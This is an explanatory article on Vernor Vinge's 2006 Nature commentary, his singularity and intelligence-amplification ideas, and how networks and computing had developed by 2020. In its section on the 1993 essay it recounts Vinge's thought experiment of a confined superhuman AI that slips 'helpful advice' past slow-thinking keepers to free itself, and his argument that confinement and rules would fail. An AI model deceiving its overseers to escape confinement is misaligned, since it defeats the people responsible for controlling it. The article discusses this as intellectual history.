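# Vernor Vinge's "The Creativity Machine" (2006): people, computers and networks as a path to greater intelligence

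## What was "The Creativity Machine", and why did Nature publish it?

"The Creativity Machine" is a short commentary on the Internet as a research tool. Vernor Vinge, an American computer scientist and novelist, wrote it for the journal *Nature*, which published it on 23 March 2006 as one of several articles on how computers might change science by 2020.

Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, then wrote full time. He died in March 2024 at 79. In several of his stories, people think partly through computers and networks. His novella *True Names*, published in 1981, was an early picture of what later writers called cyberspace. The internet then consisted of a couple of hundred host machines, according to the University of Houston's *Vernor Vinge Sees our Future*.

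Outside fiction, Vinge is best known for the technological singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and the future becomes much harder to foresee. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected people to have the means to create such an intelligence within thirty years. One route is artificial intelligence (AI), a machine that out-thinks its makers. Another is intelligence amplification (IA), which uses computers, interfaces and networks to increase people's own intellectual abilities. A biologist who can search every published genome and put a question to hundreds of colleagues overnight already has a modest form of IA. The *Nature* commentary is about people who do research over the Internet, so it is closer to IA than to AI.

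### The Venice workshop and "Towards 2020 Science"

A Microsoft project prompted the commentary. In July 2005 the company's research laboratory in Cambridge, England, brought a group of scientists to Venice for three days to discuss how computing would affect science over the next fourteen years. After four more months of analysis and debate, the group produced *Towards 2020 Science* (2006), a long report with signed sections. The group had 34 members of 12 nationalities, in fields from genetics to astronomy. Stephen Emmott, who directed Microsoft's scientific research programmes in Europe, chaired it.

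Emmott and the other members of the group mainly argued that the concepts of computer science would become part of scientific theories themselves, much as calculus had become part of physics. They distinguished this from computing, the use of computers to do calculations and store measurements, which scientists had done for half a century and everyone expected to continue. Their favourite example was the living cell, which they wanted biologists to treat as an information-processing system. Computer scientists have formal notations, called process algebras, for describing programs that run side by side and exchange messages. The group thought these notations were naturally suited to describing the signals that pass within and between cells, and saw a similar match between logic circuits and the cell's regulatory systems. They wrote that computer science was about to become as fundamental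 to biology as mathematics is to physics.

Much of the report is more down to earth and concerns data. The Sanger Centre near Cambridge already held 150 terabytes of genomic data, and its store of sequences was doubling every year. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, expected their new collider to add several petabytes (thousands of terabytes) a year. Some contributors argued that with this much data, scientists would often test a hypothesis by searching a database instead of running an experiment. The group also expected networks that join data, knowledge and scientists to transform scientific publishing, which is the part of its programme closest to Vinge's subject.

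Other contributors wanted to automate experiments as well. The section on artificial scientists in *Towards 2020 Science* describes a system in which software picks an experiment, equipment runs it, and the software uses the result to pick the next one. Its contributors thought engineers might shrink such a system onto a chip with tiny fluid channels within about ten years, and cut each cycle from hours to milliseconds.

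Microsoft released the report on 22 March 2006 with ten recommendations, mostly about science policy and education, and promised 2.5 million euros for research in the areas it covered. Microsoft's announcement, *Computing to Accelerate New Era of Scientific Discovery* (2006), credits the report with inspiring *Nature* to give part of its next issue to the future of computing in science. The announcement also includes a supportive remark from Philip Campbell, the journal's editor in chief.

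The ties between the two projects went beyond inspiration. Two of the commentators in *Nature*, Stephen Muggleton and Alexander Szalay, belonged to the Venice group, as did Timo Hannay, the director of web publishing at Nature Publishing Group. Microsoft Research also sponsored the series, which let people without a subscription read it free. These ties largely explain why the journal took up the subject that week. They are not evidence that Microsoft chose the authors or influenced what they wrote, and Vinge is not on the group's list of members. We can only guess why the editors wanted a novelist, although *Nature* had already published one of Vinge's short stories, "Win a Nobel Prize!", in 2000.

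### The series in Nature

The series had eight pieces, three of them news features by journalists. Jacqueline Ruttimann wrote about milestones in scientific computing, and Declan Butler wrote about "smart dust", sensors small and cheap enough to monitor the environment anywhere. Philip Ball wrote about quantum computers, in a feature that Nature Digest's *2020年 コンピューターと科学* (2006) carried in Japanese translation. His feature is a fair example of how the series used 2020, as a convenient marker for specialists' estimates about particular devices. Andrew Steane, a physicist at Oxford, told Ball that a practical quantum computer by 2020 was a realistic prospect. Isaac Chuang of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought such a machine would almost certainly never be a general-purpose desktop computer.

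The other five pieces were commentaries, and the boldest claim about machines came from Muggleton, who headed a computational bioinformatics laboratory at Imperial College London. Muggleton (2006), in *Exceeding human limits*, argued that automation had far more to offer science than help with handling data. That week, *The Economist* reported the argument that people can no longer spot the patterns in such large databases, so computers will have to form hypotheses, then design and run the experiments that test them (the blog post Nanopolitan's *New way of doing science* (2006) reproduces the passage). As evidence, the magazine cited an experiment by Ross King's team at Aberystwyth in Wales, in which a learning machine did better than people at selecting experiments that would discriminate between hypotheses about yeast genetics. The result is real but narrow, because choosing a good test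 between hypotheses is a smaller job than thinking of the hypotheses or deciding which questions deserve an answer. Muggleton seems to have had reservations too, since the commentary, according to Nature Digest's summary, welcomed the benefits that automation might bring but insisted that science is essentially a human activity and that progress carries dangers.

Szalay was an astrophysicist at Johns Hopkins University, and Jim Gray was a database researcher at Microsoft. In *Science in an exponential world*, Szalay and Gray (2006) observed that the amount of scientific data was doubling every year. At that rate it grows about a thousandfold in ten years, and about sixteen-thousandfold between 2006 and 2020. They traced the move from paper notebooks to huge online databases, and thought that a single research group was close to the limit of what it could get out of data by itself. Groups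 can pool their data, but incompatible formats make this difficult. In a passage quoted in opendotdotdot's *Open Data in the Age of Exponential Science*, Szalay and Gray complain of the effort that scientists waste on converting one proprietary format into another. They wanted common standards for data formats, so that one group can read another's files, and for terms, so that a word means the same thing in different databases. They also wanted standards for workflows, so that other people can repeat an analysis over the Internet. Of the four companion commentaries, this one has the most in common with Vinge's, since both concern what large numbers of people can do over a network, though Szalay and Gray dealt with the technical infrastructure.

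The remaining two were about the relation between disciplines. Brent and Bruck (2006), in *2020 computing*, asked what computer science could contribute to biology, the Venice group's favourite example. Ian Foster, a computer scientist, discussed what science and computing contribute to each other. The Venice group had similarly suggested that engineers who want computers to tolerate faults, adapt and learn could look to living things for solutions.

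### What Vinge wrote about

This account of Vinge's commentary is based on reports by readers and *Nature*'s staff, not on the text itself. Those reports are brief, and they cover the commentary's topics better than the steps of its argument.

In *The creativity machine*, a post for the do-it-yourself magazine *Make*, Torrone quotes Nature's one-line introduction to Vinge's piece. The question was what would emerge from using the Internet as a research tool, and Vinge's answer was that this would be "limited only by our imaginations". Nature Digest's editors wrote only that Vinge, a Hugo-winning science fiction novelist, was contemplating a future that we can barely imagine.

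The fullest list of topics comes from Howard Stearns, a software engineer, who posted a note the day after publication. According to Stearns (2006), in *Croquet, Nature, and Vernor Vinge*, the commentary considers the potential of three things:

- collaborative computing, in which many people use linked machines to work on the same problem;
- free and open software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on;
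- virtual worlds, lasting online three-dimensional spaces that many users share.

Vinge's example was Croquet, a platform for such spaces. The computing pioneer Alan Kay had convened the project to change how people collaborate. Users would meet in a persistent, shared three-dimensional scene and see changes to it as they happened.

Other readers also focused on the virtual worlds. Torrone introduced the piece as an article about them, and illustrated the post with a picture of a user's avatar standing in a simulated heart clinic in Second Life, then a popular virtual world. A writer for the science fiction site Futurismic described the commentary as a study of how online games and virtual worlds affect how people think, work and play, and connected it with *Rainbows End*, a novel Vinge was about to publish.

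I would not conclude from this that virtual worlds were the commentary's main subject.

Stearns, the technical lead of the University of Wisconsin's Croquet project, begins the note by trying to prevent a full mailbox, so colleagues were evidently sending in the reference. Torrone had an avatar. People with these interests were the most likely to write about the piece and to dwell on virtual worlds. *Nature*'s introduction mentions the Internet but not virtual worlds. It is safer to read them as one prominent example of a wider theme, people doing intellectual work together through software.

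### What 2020 meant

None of the contemporary descriptions supports reading "The Creativity Machine" as a prediction that the singularity would arrive by 2020, even though Vinge was the singularity's best-known advocate and the series had 2020 in its name. The date came from the Venice group. Emmott and the group's coordinator, Stuart Rison, opened Microsoft's report by saying that they were not trying to forecast. They thought fourteen years was too far ahead for that, so they had started from the problems that the world needed science to solve and asked what computing could contribute. *Nature* then adopted the same date for its series.

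Nature Digest's phrase about a barely imaginable future resembles the idea of the singularity, but no date is attached to it. Elsewhere, Vinge treated 2020 as roughly the start of the period in which the singularity was possible, not as a deadline. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), six months before the commentary, Vinge called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though the most likely future short of catastrophe. The thirty years given in the 1993 essay ran until 2023. tte.hu's *2020 utan lesz okosabb a gep nalunk*, a Hungarian account of an interview by Peter Moon of IDG Now! when Vinge was 62, describes the singularity as possible at any moment after 2020.

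### Reception

Readers welcomed the series, but most of those who singled out an article chose one other than Vinge's. Clifford Lynch, who directed the Coalition for Networked Information, a body concerned with digital scholarship, announced the report and the special issue together. In *2020 Science*, Lynch (2006) told subscribers not to miss Szalay and Gray. A blogger at opendotdotdot picked the same article, and *The Economist* covered Muggleton's. In Stoa's *Nature special on the future of scientific computing*, a blogger recommended the whole set to humanities scholars, who kept hearing at meetings that they should look at what the scientists were doing. Vinge's commentary interested mainly people who built virtual worlds or read science fiction. No scholarly discussion of it has been found so far, whereas researchers were still citing Szalay and Gray in 2023, in work on software for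 data-heavy science.

*Nature* also printed a letter about the report and the series from senior researchers in computer science. *Computing* (2006) begins by calling the prospect of advanced computation integrated with core science "exciting and promising", but the rest of its title states a complaint, "report leaps geographical barriers but stumbles over gender". The membership list could have prompted this, since all 34 names on it appear to be men's. The caption to the group photograph adds two women, Helen Parkinson as a rapporteur and Angela Still for administration. The report has this imbalance although it opens with a tribute to Rosalind Franklin, whose work on DNA, its editors wrote, "was never properly credited". The seven people who wrote *Nature*'s commentaries were also men, though the letter's title directs the criticism at Microsoft's report.

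## How did Vinge's hopes for networks differ from the 1993 singularity essay?

Vinge's later hopes for networks differed mainly in emphasis. In 1993 he already counted computer networks among the routes to the singularity, and in 2010 he was still defending the dates he had given. But in his talks between 2005 and 2012 he paid much more attention to what ordinary people could do together over a network, and he hoped this cooperation would give humanity some influence over what came next.

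### The argument of 1993

In the essay, written for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, Vinge saw four ways in which superhuman intelligence could arise:

- computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- a large network and its users could together "wake up" as one superhuman entity;
- the interface between a person and a computer could become so close that the user counts as superhuman;
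- biologists could improve the human intellect directly.

Having four routes made Vinge more confident that one would work. But they are less independent than they seem because, as he acknowledged, all but the biological one depend largely on better hardware.

Vinge expected progress to speed up once superhuman beings existed and did the inventing. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, he argued, while people can imagine an action and its consequences before they act, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at much higher speed would have a similar advantage over people. It could also design a still more intelligent mind, in less time than its own design had taken. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good had called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention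 people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge doubted that it would be, writing that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement in hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge was specific and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could leave the computers of the day short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if the minority was right, the singularity might never come.

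Vinge thought that if the singularity could happen, nobody could stop it, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A government that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, had suggested confining superhuman machines, either physically or with built-in rules, and using their results safely. Vinge answered with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. A year for you is about half a minute for them, and over several such years you could surely devise "helpful advice" that would also set you free. He expected that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous models.

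The arguments against rules and against bans therefore both assume that rivals will not hold back together. Vinge mostly asserted this rather than arguing for it, and did not discuss whether competitors could check on one another's restraint. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can start, and thought humanity could still choose the conditions under which it began. That thought led him to intelligence amplification.

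### Networks in the 1993 essay

Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, and adding to that mind should be easier than working out what it is and then building another. Progress would also come in small steps that nobody needed to recognise as leading to the singularity. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

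Several of the research projects Vinge proposed in 1993 were about groups. One was to use local networks to make teams that are more effective than their members, and to think of such a team as a "combination organism". The team would need rules of order that kept its attention on the task and separated members' knowledge from their egos. Another project was to exploit the worldwide Internet as a tool made of both people and machines. He wrote that progress was fastest in this area and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". His evidence was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He thought contemporary computer systems would break under their own complexity without the help that system administrators got from the Usenet "group mind". That phrase, which he later used as the title of a talk, referred in 1993 to people answering one another's technical questions.

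In the 1993 essay, Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would prove clearly safer than AI, and he admitted that it had not. An informal reviewer had told him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". People treat competition as deadly because of millions of years of evolution, and Vinge conceded that a creature built from scratch might be more benign. The idea of an Internet that woke up along with all mankind did not reassure him either, because it could also be seen as a nightmare. He expected minds joined at very high bandwidth to copy and merge parts of themselves, so that the idea of a separate self would stop making sense.

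### Things that know where they are

By 2005 the network in Vinge's talks included objects as well as people and computers. Speaking in April to USENIX, an association for people who build and run computer systems, Vinge (2005) proposed organising very large amounts of data on the principle that reality should be its own database. Every object would have data on what it is and where it is, and could communicate with its neighbours.

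In a talk to the American Library Association, Vinge (2011) explained more of the mechanism. Engineers would put small processors into most objects, along with sensors, storage, a means of finding their position, and effectors (devices that act on their surroundings). He called this system digital Gaia. Messages would pass from neighbour to neighbour, so each device would need only enough power for a short hop but could reach anything in the connected world. A misshelved library book, for instance, could report its own position without anyone having to correct a catalogue. Vinge thought that such a system would be easier to keep up to date than a large central server farm, and that it could store more.

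Vinge had raised a similar idea in 1993, when he remarked that if networking spread into embedded systems everywhere, it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". In both talks, he says more about how the objects would communicate than about how they would come to think. A world that keeps an accurate record of itself would be extremely useful to an intelligent being, but it would not necessarily be intelligent itself.

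### Group minds

Vinge's hopes for people are easier to follow, because he could point to things that were already happening. He told the librarians that the Internet shows the power of large numbers of educated, creative people who can communicate. He added that for almost any topic, the world's most devoted hobbyists are now "just down the hall".

In *Technology and New Populisms*, a talk for a conference called C5, Vinge (2010) proposed a zoology of online groups, treating them as new kinds of animal. An observer would record a group's size, how long it lasts, how quickly it can change its goals, how fast it recruits, how it governs itself and whether it does harm. Its members might elect leaders, follow a charismatic one, or use a commercial service, which was the most common arrangement at the time. The group might also be controlled by another group. In the same talk he described pools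 of analysts who would advise a small team in real time, such as the managers of a nuclear power plant. The analysts would need a modern equivalent of *Robert's Rules of Order*, the standard American manual for meetings, an idea much like his 1993 rules for combined teams.

Vinge extended the scheme in 2012 in a talk at Singularity University, a Californian training organisation, and now called the creatures group minds. The scheme now also covered whether a group forms from the top down or the bottom up, whether its goal is narrow or broad, and what motivates people to take part. A group could have anywhere from two members to the seven billion people then alive. The talk's host, in *Vernor Vinge on Group Minds*, described its subject as technologies that let ordinary people solve problems together with new speed and on a new scale. This notion is much looser than the merged minds of the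 1993 essay, because the people in a group mind can remain entirely separate. A sceptic could fairly call many of these groups organisations with good software. An advantage of the looser notion is that one can check whether such a group solves problems its members could not solve alone.

### Five scenarios in 2008

Between these talks, Vinge (2008) described five scenarios in *Signs of the singularity*, an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* lists them. Three of them, AI, IA and biomedical improvement of the brain, correspond to routes in the 1993 essay. The other two split its network route in two. In the Internet scenario, humanity with its networks, computers and databases becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In the digital Gaia scenario, the network of embedded processors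 reaches that level.

According to Andy Ross's abridgement of IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), Vinge expected some combination of the five scenarios. He thought the Internet scenario would leave the most room for argument about whether the singularity had happened, since there might be no explicit evidence of a superhuman player. Digital Gaia would be harder to deny, because everyday life would become so strange. The Internet scenario is therefore a problem for anyone who wants to test Vinge's ideas, because if it can come true without visible evidence, its supporters can always claim that it has.

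Eight months after Vinge's commentary appeared in *Nature*, Gary Flake, a technical fellow at Microsoft, gave a conference talk on what he called the Internet Singularity. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love the imminent internet singularity*, Flake (2006) presented it as a more modest version of Vinge's idea. Digital Scholarship's *Gary Flake's "Internet Singularity"* quotes the definition, in which a "deeper and tighter coupling" of the online and offline worlds speeds up science, business and society. Faster ordinary progress would satisfy this definition but not Vinge's, which required superhuman intelligence. Without that, he foresaw only a glut of technical riches.

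### Would the network path be gentler?

Vinge's case for the network path depends on the distinction between soft and hard takeoffs that he drew in his September 2005 talk at the Accelerating Change conference (Vinge, 2005). In a soft takeoff, the passage through the singularity takes years, and people may even disagree about when it began and ended. In a hard takeoff, it takes perhaps less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning. Vinge saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff but very few about a hard one, which would resemble a natural disaster and might be beyond any rational planning.

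He then gave reasons for pursuing a soft takeoff through IA. Thousands of researchers were already working on IA, including many who never thought about the singularity. It might let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway. Together with the Internet, it would also allow very large numbers of thoughtful people to follow what was happening and offer "safe counsel". Vinge (2007) gave one reason to trust such advisers in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, where he said that people who have hope, information and communication soon begin to behave more wisely than their elites.

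These reasons support a better supervised transition more than a slower one. Vinge said that keeping up might not slow anything down, but might only allow some thought and control. He also did not come to expect a soft takeoff. According to the foundation's summary of his 2007 talk, he said that AIs would drive the transformation and pass human ability "with shocking suddenness". The following year, in a passage that Gizmodo quotes from the *Spectrum* article, he imagined a research group whose experiment finally works and transforms the world "in just a matter of hours". As evidence that this could happen, he cited the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm and how quickly early humans had outpaced other animals.

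Critics had challenged Vinge on speed years before. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the singularity, and thirteen did so (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). One of them, the philosopher Max More, argued that even a superintelligence would have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money, and work with people and companies that move at their own pace. He expected a surge instead of a singularity. Vinge replied that he still expected an extremely fast transition, again because of the speed at which machines can run simulations, but that a slow one "would be ever so much safer, and I hope for one". His reason addresses how fast a machine can think, but More had doubted how fast it could act, since even a brilliant biologist has to wait for a cell culture to grow. If More was right, however, the delay would apply to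 every route, which would weaken the case that networks are an especially gentle one.

Vinge conceded more to Hanson, who objected to the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He admitted having no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that creatures with human-level understanding could grasp higher minds at least in general terms. He had also come to think it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be hardly deeper than a person, with a vast organisation working beneath it. This matters for the network path because advisers are of little use if they cannot understand what they are advising on.

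### The objections Vinge recorded

In the September 2005 talk, Vinge also passed on an objection from a friend, Mike Gannis. Gannis said that amplifying people may be more dangerous than building machines, because people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains, while designed machines could be much less destructive. Vinge accepted the point, which he had made in similar terms in 1993, but this time he proposed two remedies. He said that governments should encourage public research on IA, since nobody could ban secret military research on it, and that as many people as possible should benefit, because humanity as a whole is "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom".

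The second remedy explains much of his interest in networks. If the danger of IA is a small, sinister elite, the natural answer is to amplify everybody. That is only a partial answer, because the violent inheritance remains and more people now have the means to act on it. Vinge recognized this in the C5 talk, where he described technology as a race between Makers and Breakers. The Breakers are few but have the easier job, and some of them wreck good works simply because they can. He said that ten years earlier he would have expected such people to cripple anything like Wikipedia, and that its success so far was remarkable, though the story wasn't over. He also listed ways an online group can go wrong. Outsiders can hijack it, infiltrate it, feed it misinformation or overload its computers. A government may encourage a nationalist movement online and then lose control of it. He hoped that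 a broad, good-natured public would have both the wide view and the attention to detail to give the Makers an edge, but he asked in the same talk whether this was wishful thinking.

At a conference on applications of AI, Vinge (2010) also noted that there are only a few billion people, however good the networks become, while machines have much more room to grow. On that view, human guidance matters most near the beginning, and he claimed only that people were in a position to keep up with early events and "perhaps even influence them".

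Digital Gaia also has a weakness, which Vinge had raised at USENIX. As more ordinary goods come to depend on embedded chips, a single failure of semiconductor technology, such as one caused by an electromagnetic pulse attack, could do more damage at once. He wanted hobbyists to preserve older, chip-free technology, which might save civilisation even if it saved few lives.

### What had changed by 2012

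Networks had become more prominent among Vinge's routes to greater intelligence. In 2012 he called the network path the one that was most obviously a big win. The order in which he listed the routes is poor evidence of the change, because it seems to have depended on his audience. He put AI first when he spoke to AI researchers in July 2010, and humanity plus computer networks first when he spoke to librarians six months later.

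The 1993 essay considers what the world might be like a month or two, or a day or two, after the singularity. Vinge later had a name for a slower transition and some suggestions for bringing it about, but he still treated a sudden one as a serious possibility, and at times as the more likely outcome. The dangers he discussed also became more ordinary. The essay focuses mainly on extinction and the loss of the self, while the talks on networks focus on hijackers, propaganda and vandals, which people could already observe and try to counter.

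Vinge had long compared the singularity to the rise of humans among the animals, in which one species became dominant. In 2010 he thought a closer match might be the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared within a geologically short time. If so, many kinds of mind might arise together, unless the first ones blocked the rest, and people with modest enhancements would be among the first to appear.

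Vinge did not change his predicted dates for the singularity. In 2008 he stood by the 2030 date, assuming no catastrophe intervened. In 2010 he told the AI researchers that he still thought the singularity was on schedule, within the window he had given in 1993.

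## What had networks of people and computers achieved by 2020?

By the end of 2020, the fastest computers had improved about as quickly as optimists could have hoped in 2006, though the computing power that a fixed budget could buy had grown much less. People had connected fewer than half as many devices as the industry had forecast in 2010 and 2011. A few online groups had made discoveries that a single laboratory would have struggled to match. But few scientists still worked in virtual worlds, and false news was spreading faster than true news on at least one large network.

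### Computing power

Forecasts of computing power usually assume that it doubles at a fixed interval, and a small change in the interval makes a large difference. Something that doubles every 18 months doubles ten times in 15 years, so it grows about 1,000-fold. If it doubles every two years, as Moore's law usually states for the number of transistors on a chip, it grows only about 180-fold.

Supercomputers kept to the faster schedule. The TOP500 project ranks the world's fastest machines twice a year by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations. BlueGene/L, at a US government laboratory in California, led the list in TOP500's *June 2006* (2006), and Fugaku, in Kobe, Japan, led it in TOP500's *November 2020* (2020). The table compares the two machines and gives the combined speed of all 500 on each list. The 2006 total comes from Semiconductor Digest's *IBM again tops supercomputer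 list* (2006). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.

| Measure | June 2006 | November 2020 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the fastest machine | 0.28 petaflops | 442 petaflops | 1,575 times |
| Combined speed of all 500 | 2.79 petaflops | 2,430 petaflops | about 870 times |
| Processor cores in the fastest machine | 131,072 | 7,630,848 | 58 times |
| Electric power of the fastest machine | 1,433 kW | 29,899 kW | 21 times |

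The speed of the fastest supercomputer therefore doubled about every 16 months, but much of the gain came from building bigger machines. Fugaku did only about 75 times as much work per kilowatt as BlueGene/L. Growth was also slowing. The November 2020 list had the fewest new entries since the project began in 1993, and the combined speed of the listed machines had risen by only 9 per cent in six months. At that pace it would take almost four years to double.

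Computing per dollar is a better guide to what an ordinary research group could use. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by the research group Epoch AI, covers 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. These chips were designed for video games but also turned out to suit scientific calculation. The paper estimates that their calculations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which comes to about a 68-fold increase over 15 years, with an uncertainty range of about 46 to 104 times.

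A later study, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It found that the speed of these chips at standard precision doubled every 1.67 years between the mid-2000s and 2025, or about 500-fold over 15 years. Release prices doubled about every five years, or eightfold over the same period, so speed per dollar grew roughly 60-fold. The speed at which the chips could fetch data from memory grew only a little over twentyfold, so programs that mostly move data around gained less than these figures suggest.

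Vinge had based his dates for the singularity on improvements in hardware, and hardware did improve enormously, but the objects and people on the network did not follow any such regular curve.

### Connected objects

In April 2010 Hans Vestberg, the chief executive of the telecoms company Ericsson, told shareholders that there would be 50 billion connections by 2020 (*CEO to shareholders*, 2010). A year later *The Internet of Things* (Evans, 2011), a paper for the network equipment maker Cisco, gave the same figure for connected devices, including phones and computers. At the end of 2020 there were about 21.7 billion, according to IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020). Of these, 11.7 billion were things such as cars, household devices and industrial equipment, and the rest were phones, laptops and other computers.

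Evans's arithmetic helps explain the error. Evans combined an estimate of 500 million connected devices in 2003 with a finding by researchers in China that the Internet doubled in size every 5.32 years. Doubling at that rate from 500 million gives fewer than 5 billion devices in 2020. Getting close to 50 billion requires starting from the 12.5 billion devices that Evans counted for 2010. That count was probably too high, since another Cisco paper, *Embracing the Internet of Everything To Capture Your Share of $14.4 Trillion* (Bradley, Barbier and Handler, 2013), put the number of connected things at only about 10 billion three years later.

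IBM made a wilder forecast of a trillion connected devices by 2015, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016). By 2016 Evans had lowered his forecast to 30 billion for 2020, and Ericsson had lowered its forecast to 28 billion for 2021. The forecasts are only roughly comparable because some firms count phones and computers and others don't. Janna Anderson, who had surveyed more than 1,600 experts on the subject, told the magazine that people with a financial interest in enthusiastic predictions were more likely to make them.

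Vinge's digital Gaia would require most objects to be connected and able to report what and where they are. Bradley and colleagues estimated that the world contained 1.5 trillion things that might one day be connected. By that estimate, the devices online in 2020 were about 1.5 per cent of the total.

The most progress with objects had been in identifying them. Manufacturers sold over 21 billion passive radio tags in 2020, according to RAIN Alliance's *Sales Volume Outstrips Industry Forecast In Pandemic Year* (2021). Shops and warehouses attach them to goods. Each tag has a chip and an antenna but no battery, and a reader can pick up its code from less than 15 metres away, according to the standards body GS1 (2020). A librarian who walks past a tagged book with a reader can identify it. The tag cannot work out its own position or communicate with the tag on the next book, and nobody learns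 that the book is on the wrong shelf until somebody scans it.

More capable devices often could not communicate with one another either. Amazon, Apple, Google and others began work on a common standard for smart home products only in December 2019 (Apple, 2019). Before that, buyers had to check whether a light bulb would work with a particular speaker. Szalay and Gray had complained of a similar problem with scientific data.

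### Research by large groups

People using networks for research did better, although "collaboration" covers very different kinds of work. *Collective Creativity* (Yu, Nickerson and Sakamoto, 2012) sorts online projects by whether each person's task is routine and whether the result contains anything new or only adds the contributions together. It reserves the term "collective creativity" for projects in which people do difficult, uncertain work and produce something new.

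Folding@home required the least of its volunteers, who supplied computers and electricity while professional scientists did the thinking. The project simulates how proteins fold and change shape, which can reveal places for a drug to attach. Its servers divide a simulation into many short runs, send these to volunteers' computers, and combine the results into a statistical picture of how the protein moves. In early 2020 its scientists began studying the new coronavirus. The number of devices taking part rose from tens of thousands to more than a million, and in March the project estimated that their combined speed had passed 1,000 petaflops, nearly seven times that of the fastest supercomputer then on the TOP500 list. This comparison overstates Folding@home's advantage, because its runs are largely independent, while the TOP500 test requires processors to exchange data constantly. The simulations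 showed how the virus's spike protein opens and revealed dozens of hidden pockets in viral proteins that drugs might target.

In Galaxy Zoo, which astronomers launched in 2007, volunteers classified galaxies by eye. A survey telescope had photographed nearly 900,000 galaxies, far more than a few experts could sort, and the software of the time was poor at judging their shapes. The website showed people one galaxy at a time and asked whether it was, for example, a spiral or a smooth ellipse. About 100,000 people made more than 40 million classifications, and software combined the votes on each galaxy. This routine work also led to discoveries. Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, asked about a strange glowing object in one picture. It turned out to be a huge cloud of gas lit up by a galaxy whose bright core had since faded. Yu and colleagues gave much of the credit for such projects to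 the people who designed them.

Players of Foldit, an online game about proteins, pulled and twisted a model of a protein on the screen. The software gave higher scores to shapes with lower energy, because a protein's natural shape usually has very low energy. In a test published in 2010, the players did better than a leading prediction program on five of ten proteins and about as well on three. The next year, players built a model of an enzyme from a monkey virus that was good enough for scientists to work out the enzyme's structure, which other methods had failed to do for more than a decade.

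Foldit's designers also let players save a series of moves as a script and share it. Yu and colleagues describe how players used these scripts to develop an algorithm at about the same time as a team of scientists did, and how the players' version worked better within the game. This is the closest of these cases to a group that improves its own methods. Players decided which unpromising shapes were worth pursuing, and the computer handled the calculations and scoring.

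Polymath was a group of mathematicians working in public. In early 2009 Timothy Gowers of Cambridge University invited readers of his blog to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, if you mark any fixed share of the squares on a noughts-and-crosses board, however small the share, your marks must include a complete line once the board has enough dimensions. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments, and Gowers announced that the main problem was probably solved. The group later published a full proof under a shared pseudonym. The computers did little except carry and store the conversation. Amateurs made useful contributions, but the participants also included Gowers and Terence Tao, both winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

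Yu and colleagues chose their examples from projects that other researchers had written about, so failed projects are probably missing. Wikipedia, the most famous case, does not meet their definition of collective creativity because its rules forbid original research, although writing an article is hard.

### Virtual worlds

Readers of Vinge's *Nature* commentary had been most excited about virtual worlds, and for a few years scientists took them seriously. In July 2007 the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge published a review in *Science* that recommended Second Life and the online game World of Warcraft as places to run experiments, observe communities as an anthropologist would, or analyse markets and social networks. *Scientific research potential of virtual worlds* (Bownds, 2007) quotes Bainbridge's bolder suggestion that many virtual worlds might teach scientific habits of mind better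 than traditional schools, because their inhabitants constantly have to experiment and work out probabilities.

George Djorgovski, an astronomer at the California Institute of Technology, went further and moved some of his working life into Second Life. In *A New World Overture*, written in 2008, he names Vinge among the technology's prophets. Nearly 300 universities had a presence in Second Life by then, though only about 60,000 of its 15 million registered users were typically online at once. Djorgovski and several colleagues ran the Meta Institute for Computational Astrophysics, which held seminars and public lectures there. They also built three-dimensional displays of data on stars and galaxies that several people could walk around together. He found a conversation between avatars much more convincing than a video conference, and expected the technology to make working from home practical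 at last. The institute closed in 2012.

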